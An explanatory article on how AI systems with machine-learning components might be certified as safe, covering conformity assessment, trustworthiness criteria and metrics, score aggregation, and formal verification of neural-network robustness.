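# Can AI safety be certified? From trustworthiness characteristics to measurable safety assurance

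## What does it mean to certify that an AI system is safe?

In safety certification, an independent body states in writing that a product, process or organisation meets requirements set in advance. Aircraft and railway signalling have been certified this way for decades. Regulators and standards bodies are now trying to extend the practice to artificial intelligence, especially to systems with a machine-learning component, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Technical standards, purchasing contracts and laws such as the EU's AI Act call for these systems to be safe, robust, explainable and reliable in service. These broad qualities are known as trustworthiness characteristics. Much of the difficulty of certifying AI arises because a certifier can attest only to what someone can check.

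### Who assesses, and what

*Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard from ISO/IEC, defines the official vocabulary. Conformity assessment is the demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled, and a specified requirement is a "need or expectation that is stated". The maker carries out a first-party assessment. A customer, or someone acting for users, carries out a second-party assessment, and ISO/IEC include regulators who protect consumers in this group. A third party is independent of the maker and has no interest as a user. The resulting statement is called a declaration if the maker issues it and a certification if a third party does. In accreditation, a third party attests that a certifier or testing laboratory is competent and impartial.

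A certificate is therefore only as good as the requirements behind it. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a coffee pot. If the standard covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element, a pot can fully conform and still be dangerous. ISO/IEC also note that a statement of conformity carries no legal guarantee of its own.

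A certificate's meaning also depends on whether it covers an organisation, a development process or the product itself. Many well-known certificates cover an organisation. An auditor checks that a company has the policies that a management standard such as ISO 9001 demands, and that it follows them, but the company can still make a bad product. For machine learning, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) distinguishes between certifying the process and certifying the product. This white paper came from the certification workgroup of DEEL, a French-Canadian research programme, and the workgroup included engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and the French railway SNCF. In process-based certification, which most current safety standards use, the assurance comes from the developer having completed a prescribed series of steps. In property-based certification,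 the developer shows that the finished product has a given set of properties. It is hard to prove that the chosen properties are enough to make the product safe, and the workgroup knew of no agreed set.

### A car that brakes for pedestrians

In a car with a camera behind the windscreen, a neural network can process each frame and output a box around every person in it. If one of those people is in the car's path and too close, the car brakes without waiting for the driver. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an open-source demonstrator of such a system, which runs in a simulator.

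Zeller's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* lists two hazards for a small Siemens rover with a similar function: collision and unintended stop. The car has the same two. It may fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it may brake hard for a shadow and be hit from behind. Reducing one hazard tends to increase the other. The network gives each box a confidence score, and engineers choose the score above which the car brakes. With a lower threshold, the car misses fewer people but brakes needlessly more often.

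Safety engineers distinguish between hazards, failures, errors and faults. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a hazard as a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm, where risk combines the severity of the harm with its frequency. A failure is a departure from specified or expected behaviour. An error is an incorrect internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the underlying cause. For the car, the fault might be a training set with hardly any wheelchair users in it. The error would then be a frame in which the network puts no box around a wheelchair user, and the failure would be that the car does not brake. If a radar detects the same person and the car brakes, the error does not lead to a failure.

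A system can be hazardous even when no part of it malfunctions. ISO 26262, the established safety standard for road vehicles, covers malfunctions. Borg and colleagues point out that a system can satisfy this standard and still be hazardous because its perception is inadequate. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of that sort.

For Bloomfield and Rushby, assurance is a rationally justified claim that failures will not exceed some bound. Scoring better than last year's model is not enough. How low the bound must be depends on the harm. Under aviation rules, a catastrophic failure should not be expected in the whole operating life of an aircraft type, which is roughly 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each. This means no more than about one such failure in a billion flight hours.

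Industries use integrity levels to match the evidence they require to the danger of a failure. Aviation has five Development Assurance Levels, from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to A, where it would be catastrophic. Cars have Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, and industrial and railway systems have Safety Integrity Levels. Higher levels impose stricter development rules. For the most critical aircraft software, for example, tests must exercise every condition that contributes to a decision in the code. Delseny and colleagues explain that this approach relies on the premise that stricter rules leave fewer mistakes in the design. The level is not based on a count of failures in the finished software.

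### Training, testing and the operational design domain

Engineers usually build a pedestrian detector by supervised learning. They collect images, human annotators draw a box around each pedestrian, and an optimisation program adjusts a neural network's parameters until its boxes come close to theirs. A loss function L assigns a penalty L(f(x), y) to the gap between the network's output f(x) for an image x and the correct answer y. The program searches for parameters that make the average penalty over the training images small.

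The result will differ from the ideal detector even when its developers are careful. Delseny and colleagues give three reasons: the chosen type of network may be unable to represent the ideal function, the training images are only a sample of the world, and the search may miss the best available parameters.

A network can do well on images from its training and badly on others, so developers hold some images back for testing. SMIRK's developers used development data for training, internal test data for checking the model during development, and verification data that had no influence on training. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adds that a separate team should specify and collect the verification data. The final test estimates how often the detector errs on images like those in the verification set. If the images in service are different,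 the estimate may no longer hold. This problem is called distribution shift. The National Academies describe a common case in medicine, in which developers train an imaging system on patients of a university hospital and the system is then used at a hospital for veterans or rural patients, where conditions that were rare in the training data are common.

Developers therefore state the conditions in which the system is meant to work, called its operational design domain, and any safety claim applies only within that domain. For the car, the domain might be urban roads in daylight, without snow, below a certain speed.

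For some systems the domain is easy to write down. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche et al., 2026) describes a neural network from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off. It uses 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, each sampled 25 times at half-second intervals. A lower and an upper limit for each parameter define the domain, and a few simple rules mark the estimate as invalid when an input falls outside it. Such limits on pixel values would not separate light rain from heavy rain, so the car may need a second learned component to recognise that it has left its domain, and that component will make errors too.

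### How conventional software gets approved

In Bloomfield and Rushby's account of conventional software, engineers first look for hazards and change the design to remove or reduce them. They then write requirements for what the system must bring about in the world, and from these they derive specifications for how the system will do it. Programmers implement the specifications. Three things must then be shown: that the specifications are correct and complete with respect to the requirements (intent), that the code is correct and complete with respect to the specifications (correctness), and that any part of the code that no requirement called for has no unacceptable effect (innocuity).

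Traceability connects all of this. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) shows how it works under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. Each function in the code links to a low-level requirement, each low-level requirement to a high-level one, and each high-level requirement to a system requirement. An assessor can pick any function and find out why it is there, or pick any requirement and look for the code and tests that implement and verify it. In practice, according to *ReqToCode* (2026), teams typically keep these links in spreadsheets or separate tools, and the record stops matching the code as both change. A diligent team can repair this.

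### Where the trace breaks

A learned component breaks the trace, and more careful work cannot restore it. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) explains that programmers write rules from which the behaviour follows deductively, whereas training arrives at the rules inductively, from examples. Nobody derived a particular weight in the network from a low-level requirement, so the weight cannot be traced back to one.

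For the systems at issue here, the failure seems to arise because the requirements do not determine what the network's output should be. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) instead attributes it to a loss of determinism, on the grounds that traceability assumes the same input always gives the same output and a neural network does not satisfy that assumption. But a network whose weights are frozen can be perfectly repeatable, and Valot and colleagues require the version on board to reproduce the trained model's output exactly. *Fifty Years* also quotes a better formulation, from a report on neural networks in aviation, that the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic".

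For the helicopter model, Valot and colleagues state that they cannot specify an expected output for a specific input, so they replace the ordinary requirement with thresholds for overall performance. The mean error on independent test data must stay below 3% of the maximum take-off weight, and the model must account for more than 80% of the variance in the helicopter's true weight. There must also be at least a 99% probability that these figures, measured over the entire operational design domain, lie within 5% of their test values. The engineers can trace these requirements into the software that runs the network. They store the network's weights in a separate data file, which they can replace without changing the code.

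This is a gain because an assessor can check every one of those numbers, but it is weaker than what it replaces. A mean error below 3% still allows the estimate to be badly wrong on an occasional take-off, and the requirements do not specify which one.

The pedestrian detector is harder to specify, because weight at least has a definition. When Delseny and colleagues try to define "pedestrian", they start with the dictionary's "a person going on foot", which excludes people in wheelchairs. "Person" includes them, but it has to be defined in turn, which leads to "human", and none of these definitions gives criteria that can be checked in an image. They conclude that the dataset has to count as part of the specification and meet the same standards, including completeness, which no dataset can achieve. As the National Academies observe, nobody can collect data for every possible combination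 of inputs, so safety depends on the assumption that the network behaves sensibly between its examples.

Training examples can also specify behaviour that nobody intended. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. The standard of innocuity requires someone to find that behaviour and show that it is harmless, but no line of code contains it.

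Integrity levels also fall short for learned components. They work by reducing engineering mistakes, but a learned component makes errors even when the engineers make none. Delseny and colleagues argue that if its error rate is far above the acceptable risk, applying the development standards more strictly does not help, and something independent of the model has to catch its errors.

The workgroup sorted the difficulties into seven challenges in 2021. The right-hand column applies them to the car.

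| Challenge | In the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic assessment | Errors per image have to become dangerous events per hour of driving. |
| Resilience | The car must stay safe when the detector is wrong, and a second network may be wrong about the same images. |
| Specifiability | Written requirements do not settle who counts as a pedestrian. |
| Data quality and representativeness | The images should match the roads in the operational design domain, but nobody knows the full distribution of what happens there. |
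| Explainability | After a crash, investigators need to find out why the car did not brake. |
| Robustness | A slight change to an image should not make a person vanish from the output. |
| Verifiability | Tests cover a minute share of possible images, and formal proofs cover only some properties. |

The workgroup considered only models that finish learning before they enter service, which are easier to certify. Tambon and colleagues found in the same year that no method existed for certifying machine-learning software, even of this kind. ED-324, the aviation guidance that Valot and colleagues follow, was still in preparation in 2026.

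An assessor evaluating the braking system cannot wait for all seven to be solved. The assessor has to determine whether, within the stated operational design domain, the car will fail to brake for a person less often than one fixed rate and brake unnecessarily less often than another, and what evidence would justify believing this. Both rates are acceptance criteria, which are thresholds set before the evidence comes in, and the word "safe" does not specify either of them.

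## How are trustworthiness characteristics turned into measurable criteria?

Turning "safe" into a rate that an assessor can check requires deciding which characteristics count, what each word means, what to measure and how good the result must be. Governments and standards bodies have published lists of characteristics, which mostly help with the first of these decisions.

### Three official lists

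NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI risk management framework, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Four pair related qualities: validity with reliability, security with resilience, accountability with transparency, and explainability with interpretability. The other three are safety, privacy and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI also settled on seven. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems* (Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir, 2024) uses the group's seven as the basis of a scheme for assessing systems under the AI Act. ISO/IEC's 2022 vocabulary of trustworthiness has fifteen, which *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning for Visual Inspection* (2023) reproduces.

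| Characteristic | NIST | EU expert group | ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Yes | Yes, joined with technical robustness | Yes |
| Robustness | No heading | Yes, joined with safety | Yes |
| Accuracy | No heading | Under robustness and safety | Yes |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes, joined with data governance | Yes |
| Transparency | Yes, joined with accountability | Yes | Yes |
| Accountability | Yes, joined with transparency | Yes | Yes |
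| Explainability | Yes | Under transparency | No |
| Fairness | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human oversight | No heading | Yes | "Controllability" comes closest |
| Society and environment | No heading | Yes | No |
| Usability | No heading | No heading | Yes |

Safety, privacy, transparency and accountability are on all three lists. Explainability and fairness are missing from ISO/IEC's list, and only the European group's list has a heading for society and the environment. A supplier who claims to have covered "trustworthiness" may therefore have addressed a different set of characteristics depending on the list used.

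The lists also change. Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, cite a 2019 NIST plan with nine characteristics, including accuracy and objectivity. Neither is a heading in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which now carries a notice announcing another revision. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences. The history of NIST's list fits their conclusion that trustworthiness is a contested concept "shaped by those with the power to define it".

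The lists also disagree on priorities. Stettinger and colleagues describe the European requirements as equally important and mutually supportive. NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and the base for the other characteristics. It also calls for its users to balance trade-offs among the characteristics.

### One word, several meanings

NIST defines a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. "Defined conditions" can usefully be read as the operational design domain, but the definition sets no acceptable failure rate. Taken literally, it rules out any car that ever fails to brake for a pedestrian, so no real car would meet it. A car could meet Bloomfield and Rushby's version, which requires failures to stay below a bound, and an assessor could check that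 it does.

"Precision" is worse, because it has unrelated meanings in measurement and machine learning. *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment* (Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka et al., 2024) gives ISO's definitions for measurement. Trueness is how close a measured value is to the known one, precision is how close repeated measurements are to each other, and accuracy combines the two. Bathroom scales that always read two kilograms too heavy are precise but not true. In machine learning, precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, which has nothing to do with repeated measurements. A detector that makes the same mistake every time it sees the same image is perfectly precise in ISO's sense.

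Robustness has a similar problem. In the IEEE software glossary that Mattioli and colleagues quote, a robust system keeps working when it receives invalid inputs or operates under stressful conditions. Machine-learning engineers often use the word more narrowly, to mean that a small change to an input doesn't change the output. They can sometimes prove this mathematically. A detector may have this narrower property and still fail under stressful conditions, such as mud on the camera lens.

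Awadid and colleagues warn that systems engineers, safety engineers, data engineers and AI scientists may understand accuracy differently. An assessor should therefore ask for the formula used to calculate accuracy before looking at the score.

### What builders ask and what users ask

Terrier (2023), who directs programmes at the French public research institute CEA List, sorts the characteristics into usage and engineering viewpoints in *No Trust without regulation!*. The usage viewpoint concerns whether people will accept the system, so it emphasises explanations for the user, transparency, fairness and effects on society. The engineering viewpoint concerns whether the system can qualify for its job. It covers operating safety, reliability, cybersecurity, robustness, uncertainty, traceability and whether engineers can understand and predict the system's internal behaviour. For the pedestrian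 detector, the two viewpoints might lead to the following questions.

| Characteristic | Engineering viewpoint | Usage viewpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | How often does the detector miss a person in the car's path, within the operational design domain? | Will the car brake for someone who steps into the road? |
| Quality of service | Does the detector process every frame in time, and how often does it raise a false alarm? | Is the braking function available on most trips, and does it leave the driver alone otherwise? |
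| Explainability | Which parts of the image and of the network produced this box? | Why did the car just brake? |
| Fairness | What is the miss rate for children, and for wheelchair users? | Is everyone on the pavement equally well protected? |
| Transparency | Can an assessor trace the domain's limits to the tests? | Does the driver know when the function has switched itself off? |

Users' expectations can be demanding. *An overview of key trustworthiness attributes and KPIs*, a survey from the French programme Confiance.ai, mentions safe delivery of the expected service, quality and continuity of that service, and no surprises, such as a system acting without informing its users.

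Terrier observes that the engineering viewpoint predominates when companies set up certification for critical systems. This is understandable, since engineers have the methods for checking things, but it carries a risk for people outside the car. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians and the detector misses only the ten in wheelchairs. Its overall miss rate is 1%, but its miss rate for wheelchair users is 100%. This failure is both a fairness problem and a safety problem, and an engineer finds it only by counting errors separately for each group.

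*Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde et al., 2022) describes how builders can write such concerns into a specification. They start from the operational design domain and list the attributes in which the images should vary, such as weather, road type and the presence of pedestrians. They then turn each requirement on the component into requirements on the data, the model or both, and state performance objectives as numbers with tolerances. For example, "the car brakes for pedestrians at dusk" might become a minimum number of dusk images with people at various distances, plus a minimum share of those people that the model must find.

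An outside inspector needs scores, methods and thresholds, according to Delaborde (2022) in *Can we measure trust?*, a talk from the French national metrology laboratory LNE. A score is the result of a computation or an observation, a method is the design of the experiment that produces it, and a threshold is the range of acceptable values. Delaborde found that scores and methods were already available for reliability and accuracy. Safety, the characteristic that matters most for certification, was still among the notions "not fully defined yet", along with auditability and absence of bias.

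### Can trustworthiness be measured at all?

One objection to measurable criteria is that nobody can measure trustworthiness in the strict sense used in metrology, the science of measurement. Mattioli and colleagues describe measurement in this sense as comparing a physical property with a reference quantity of the same kind. A laboratory can compare the mass of a bag of flour with a reference kilogram, but it has no reference unit of trustworthiness to compare an AI system with.

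ETSI's *Harmonized Documentation Guidelines for Trustworthy AI Systems* (2026), a presentation from a European standards body, seems to take the opposite view and calls trustworthiness a "mixture of many measurable characteristics". The two positions are compatible because characteristics can be measurable individually without sharing a unit. For example, a patient's height and temperature are both measurable, but combining them into one score would require deciding how much weight to give each.

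Mattioli and colleagues accept the objection and work with scales instead. They can place each attribute on a numerical scale, an ordinal scale, which only ranks, or a nominal scale, which only sorts into kinds. This is a sensible concession, but the type of scale limits what anyone can do with the result. A miss rate is numerical, so 2% is twice as bad as 1%. If a panel grades a system's explanations from 1 to 5, the grades only give an order. Nobody knows whether the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, but averaging the grades means assuming that it is. Usability and interpretability depend on this kind of human judgement, so Mattioli and colleagues ask for rigorous procedures to manage the subjectivity.

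### From a tree of attributes to indicators

The most developed attempt to turn characteristics into a score comes from Confiance.ai, a state-funded research programme whose members included Thales, Valeo, CEA and LNE. It ran from 2021 to September 2024, according to ActuIA's *Confiance.ai a European roadmap for the industrialization of trustworthy AI*. The method that Mattioli and colleagues published in 2023 borrows from multi-criteria decision aiding, a family of techniques for comparing options with different strengths. It has four steps: build a tree of attributes, find an indicator for each, convert the indicators to a common scale, and combine them.

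The root of the tree is the overall evaluation, and the leaves are attributes simple enough to assess directly. The 2023 tree has four main branches, for technology, interaction with people, ethics, and intermediaries such as auditors and certifiers. Explainability could go under either interaction or ethics, and the programme admits that it placed such items arbitrarily. By 2024, Awadid and colleagues had a different top level with six groups: data quality, dependability, operability, robustness, explainability and human control. In their scheme, every leaf needs a clear observable, either a metric or an expected proof. They add that nobody can assess the attributes until the operational design domain is clearly defined, and that it is vague for many AI prototypes.

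Some indicators are easy to compute but also easy to read too much into. The programme measures data completeness by dividing the number of items that are not missing by the total number of items. A pedestrian dataset with no missing images or annotations would score 1 even if it contained no wheelchair users, so this measure falls far short of the completeness that Delseny and colleagues wanted from a dataset serving as a specification.

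A formula can also contain expert judgement that is easy to overlook. The indicator for timeliness is (1 − age / shelf life)^s, where experts estimate both the shelf life of the data and the exponent s. For one-year-old images with a four-year shelf life, the indicator is 0.75 if s is 1 and about 0.56 if s is 2.

### Precision and recall

For a detector, most indicators start from four counts. A true positive is a person whom the detector finds, and a false negative is a person whom it misses. A false positive is a box around something that is not a person. A true negative is an empty place that the detector correctly leaves alone. From the counts come two ratios:

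precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that contain a person, and recall is the share of the people that the detector finds. In a comment on their list of metrics, Mattioli and colleagues confuse the two by stating that a precision close to 1 means the model missed no true positives, which describes recall.

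The mistake would matter in an assessment. Suppose the test images show 200 people and the detector draws 160 boxes, 152 of which contain a person. Its precision is 152/160, or 0.95, and its recall is 152/200, or 0.76. A reader who followed the mistaken comment would conclude from the 0.95 that the detector hardly misses anyone, when it has missed 48 of the 200 people.

Many engineers report the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For this detector it is about 0.84. A second detector that draws 250 boxes and finds 190 of the 200 people has a precision of 0.76, a recall of 0.95, and the same F1 score. It misses ten people instead of 48 but raises 60 false alarms instead of eight. Scoring the two detectors equally is hard to defend if the errors have such different consequences.

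Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, can be even less informative. Fraunhofer IAIS's *AITA AI trustworthiness assessment* calls it highly misleading when it is the only measure. *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, the announcement of a 2025 competition, describes a set of 22,851 photographs of car-body welds from Renault, of which only 500 show a defective weld. A program that answered "OK" every time would be right for almost 98% of the images and would find no defects.

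### Putting everything on one scale

Recall is a proportion, response time is in milliseconds, and grades for explanations are ranks, so the programme converts each to a score between 0 (total absence of the property) and 1 (complete satisfaction) before combining them. The conversion is called a utility function and should express how satisfied the stakeholders would be with each level. Mattioli and colleagues recommend building it with MACBETH, a technique that uses people's judgements of how much better one level is than another.

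The way a measurement is converted into a score can decide the outcome of an assessment. Suppose a detector misses 3% of pedestrians. One engineer subtracts the miss rate from 1 and gives the detector 0.97. Another starts from a requirement that allows 0.1% misses, assigns 1 for meeting it and 0 for a miss rate of 3% or worse, and so gives the same detector 0. Both scales run from 0 to 1 and reward fewer misses. If the safety score is 0.97, giving safety more weight won't reveal that the detector fails the requirement.

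### Combining the scores

The last step needs an aggregation function F, which takes the separate scores and returns one. Mattioli and colleagues require that F gives 0 if all the scores are 0, gives 1 if they are all 1, and never falls when a score rises. These conditions are reasonable and very weak. Both the average and the minimum satisfy them, and the two can rank systems in opposite orders:

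| | Accuracy | Robustness | Explainability | Safety | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| System B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

By the average, A is the better system. By the minimum, B is better by a wide margin.

Giving safety more weight makes a low safety score harder to offset with high scores elsewhere, but not impossible. If the other three characteristics share the remaining weight equally, B overtakes A once safety has a little over 30% of the total. But even with half of the weight on safety, a system that scores 0.20 for safety and 1 for everything else gets 0.60, and ranks above a system that scores 0.59 throughout.

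A weighted sum also assumes that the criteria are independent. Mattioli and colleagues call this a major limitation because criteria often interact, and they suggest the Choquet integral instead. It assigns a weight to every combination of criteria as well as to each criterion alone, so two qualities can count for much more together than separately.

Take two criteria, safety and quality of service. Give each of them a weight of 0.3 alone, and give the pair a weight of 1. Both criteria reach at least the lower of the two scores, so that part counts in full. Only one criterion reaches any higher, so the excess counts at 0.3:

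combined score = lower score × 1 + (higher score − lower score) × 0.3

For scores of 0.9 and 0.2, this gives 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.41. For 0.55 and 0.55 there is no excess, so the result is 0.55. Both pairs average 0.55, but the Choquet integral gives the unbalanced pair a lower score. Stakeholders can choose how much imbalance lowers the score by setting the weight of each criterion alone. A weight of 0.5 for each would give the ordinary average, and a weight of 0 would give the minimum.

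They still let a gain on one criterion offset a low score on another, unless they count only the lowest score. If the system with scores of 0.9 for service and 0.2 for safety raises its service score to 1, its combined score rises from 0.41 to 0.44 with no change in safety. The method also needs 2ⁿ − 2 weights for n criteria, which is two for a pair, 14 for four and 62 for six, and a committee is unlikely to have a considered opinion on all 62.

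### What the programme did next

In 2023 the aggregation step was described as work in progress. A year later, the same programme's *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI* (Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) based aggregation on tropical algebra. In this branch of mathematics, "adding" two numbers means taking the smaller one (or, in another version, the larger), and "multiplying" them means adding them in the ordinary way. This makes worst-case rules such as the minimum easy to write.

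The rule that the community actually used in public was simpler. Confiance.ai's work passed to the European Trustworthy AI Association, founded in Brussels in September 2025, and the people involved ran the competition on Renault's welds that year. Each entry had to look at a photograph and answer "OK", "defective" or "unknown", with the unknown cases going to a human operator. *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* gives the scoring rules. The organisers computed an indicator for each of six attributes, rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1, and took a weighted average:

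| Attribute | Weight |
|---|---|
| Performance | 0.30 |
| Robustness to blur, lighting, rotation and shifts | 0.25 |
| Detecting images outside the intended conditions | 0.20 |
| Quality of the uncertainty estimates | 0.15 |
| Generalisation to new types of weld | 0.05 |
| Handling gradual drift in the images | 0.05 |

The organisers took safety seriously in one part of the calculation, where they set the penalty for passing a defective weld at 3,000, against 30 for rejecting a good one and 41 for answering "unknown" when the weld is defective. But these penalties make up only 40% of the performance indicator, which is itself 30% of the total. Before rescaling, the penalty for missed defects in the main test can therefore lower the total score by at most 12 points out of 100 through this indicator. The same penalties also affect the indicators for uncertainty, generalisation and drift. Even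 so, a weighted average lets an entry make up for some missed defects with better robustness, although the announcement had called minimising them imperative.

The organisers tested the scoring on artificial entries before relying on it. They adjusted the scales until a perfect entry scored 100, one with roughly 3% errors scored about 90 on most attributes, and one that always answered "OK" scored very low. In June 2025 they replaced precision with F1 as the main measure of performance and robustness. This was an improvement if "defective" is the positive class, because precision does not count defects wrongly labelled "OK".

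Other details show how a criterion can differ from the characteristic it stands for. The announcement listed explainability, meaning how well the system helps the operator find the defect, as an attribute to be scored. It was the attribute closest to the usage viewpoint, but it is not among the six in the protocol. The announcement also set the operational design domain at rotations of up to 10 degrees and shifts of up to 100 pixels, whereas the protocol tested rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 20 pixels. A robustness score from those tests therefore includes rotations outside the stated domain and omits shifts of more than 20 pixels within it.

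The European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025) reports that more than a thousand submissions raised the aggregate trust score from 30 to 85, and that the industrial sponsor of each challenge chooses the attributes and metrics. This suits a competition, and the rise probably reflects real progress. But the score is of little use to a safety assessor, who cannot work out from an 85 how many defective welds the winning system would let through.

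Some of the same researchers now seem to be moving away from single scores. In *Introducing RUM*, Gonzalez, Cantat and Pasini (2025) announce a framework for assessing AI components throughout their life. It includes new trust metrics, many of which they describe as "of non-aggregative nature".

### Should safety be open to trade at all?

A combined score could help buyers, who have to choose one system and may be unable to do so from a report with dozens of separate results. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) argues that this complexity could keep people from using trustworthiness research. It proposes a method that derives one number from the characteristics users value, and reports that the method outperforms plain averaging and Pareto comparison on assessments of large language models. Pareto comparison ranks one system above another only if it is at least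 as good on every criterion and better on at least one, so it cannot rank the earlier systems A and B, since each is better than the other on some criterion.

Trade-offs also exist when nobody writes them down. The car's braking threshold, for instance, trades missed pedestrians against needless braking. A published weight at least lets outsiders see how much one error counts against the other, and object if they disagree.

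Excellent explanations still do not justify certifying a system with poor safety, because they do not help the people it injures. Some designers of combined scores therefore add a veto. In the Lamarr Institute's *The FRIES Trust Score*, assessors rate risks to fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety from 0 to 10, multiply three ratings for each risk and take the cube root. One zero for a sufficiently serious risk brings the overall score to zero, regardless of the other results. But the veto works only at zero. Ratings of 1, 10 and 10 give 4.6, so an assessor unsure whether to give a 0 or a 1 is choosing between a rejection and a middling score.

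Separate thresholds handle this better. The helicopter weight estimator, for example, has one limit on the mean error and another on the variance explained, and it must meet both. The European expert group's seven requirements also make most sense as separate thresholds. Stettinger and colleagues write that a high-risk system must fulfil all seven. If so, "equally important" should mean that failing any one requirement disqualifies the system, rather than that each counts for a seventh of the score.

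Given the metrological objection, thresholds have another advantage because each can stay in its own unit. An assessor can require a pedestrian miss rate below one figure, a false-alarm rate below another and a response time below a third without deciding how much faster a response would have to be to offset a higher miss rate. Taking the minimum still requires a common scale, because it involves comparing, for example, a safety score of 0.2 with an explainability score of 0.7.

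The drawback is that a system just above a threshold passes and one just below it fails, although the difference may be within the error of the test. A very strict limit on one characteristic could also keep out a system that would save lives compared with the cars now on the road. Both problems are reasons to choose limits carefully and revise them, including the cut-off on a combined score.

It seems best to use the methods in sequence. For the pedestrian detector, the assessor would first apply limits on needless braking and on missed people, both overall and for each group, such as wheelchair users. A manufacturer could then use any weighted score to choose among the detectors that passed. Certification needs only the limits, because it does not have to rank a product against its competitors.

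## What can be proved about a neural network's robustness?

A test can estimate how often a detector misses people, but it doesn't show what the detector does with untested images. Robustness to small changes in the input is one characteristic that software can sometimes prove or disprove for every image in a region at once. Much of the interest in this comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's answer.

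### Local and global robustness

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, define local robustness for a network N that assigns a class N(x) to each input x. The network is δ-locally robust at an input x₀ if

N(x) = N(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ

The bars stand for a distance, usually L∞ or L2. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the input. If δ is 1/255, every colour value in the image may change by up to one brightness level out of 255. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it restricts the total change but allows a few pixels to change a lot.

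A proof of local robustness holds for one image, x₀, and may not hold for others. Someone also has to choose δ, the largest change to the image that the proof covers. δ should be larger for an image of a person in plain view than for one on the borderline between a person and a lamp post.

A classifier is robust on all inputs if any two inputs within δ of each other get the same class. If inputs can vary continuously, only a classifier that always gives the same answer meets this definition. A pedestrian detector that met it would be useless, because it would have to give the same answer for every image. Any classifier that gives at least two different answers has a boundary between them, and inputs on opposite sides of that boundary can be arbitrarily close together. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) describes a classifier with a single input, trained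 on five points. It gets all five right but switches class at about 0.695, only 0.005 from the training point at 0.7.

Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that efforts to certify robustness are futile. This seems too strong, because a certificate limited to stated inputs and a stated δ can be true and informative.

Weaker global definitions avoid the problem at the boundary. Katz and colleagues require the network's confidence in each class to differ by less than ε between any two inputs within δ of each other in a chosen region. Another approach adds a class for inputs near a boundary, so that the network can decline to answer there. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) found no agreed definition.

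Global robustness is also harder to check. A local check fixes x₀ and searches only its small neighbourhood, whereas a global check fixes neither input, so the software must analyse two copies of the network at once, over a much larger region. In 2017 Katz and colleagues could check local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen. The region may also contain a lot of meaningless noise that no camera would record, as *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) points out. Some analysts instead check local robustness at a sample of inputs, which scales better but gives only a probabilistic bound for the rest.

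### Proof by bounds and branching

Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Once it is clear which ReLUs receive positive numbers, the whole network reduces to linear equations, which computers solve easily. But n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations of "on" and "off", so a verifier tries to avoid going through them all:

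1. It starts from the opposite of the property, that some input within δ of x₀ gets a different class.
2. From the range allowed for each input, it computes layer by layer the range of values that each neuron could take. This step is called bound propagation. A ReLU whose incoming range is entirely positive or entirely negative needs no further attention.
3. If the ranges at the output leave no room for a different class, the proof is complete.
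4. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, for example into the case where one undecided ReLU is on and the case where it is off. Each case has tighter ranges, and the verifier repeats the steps for both.
5. It also searches for an actual input that breaks the property. If it finds one, the property is false.

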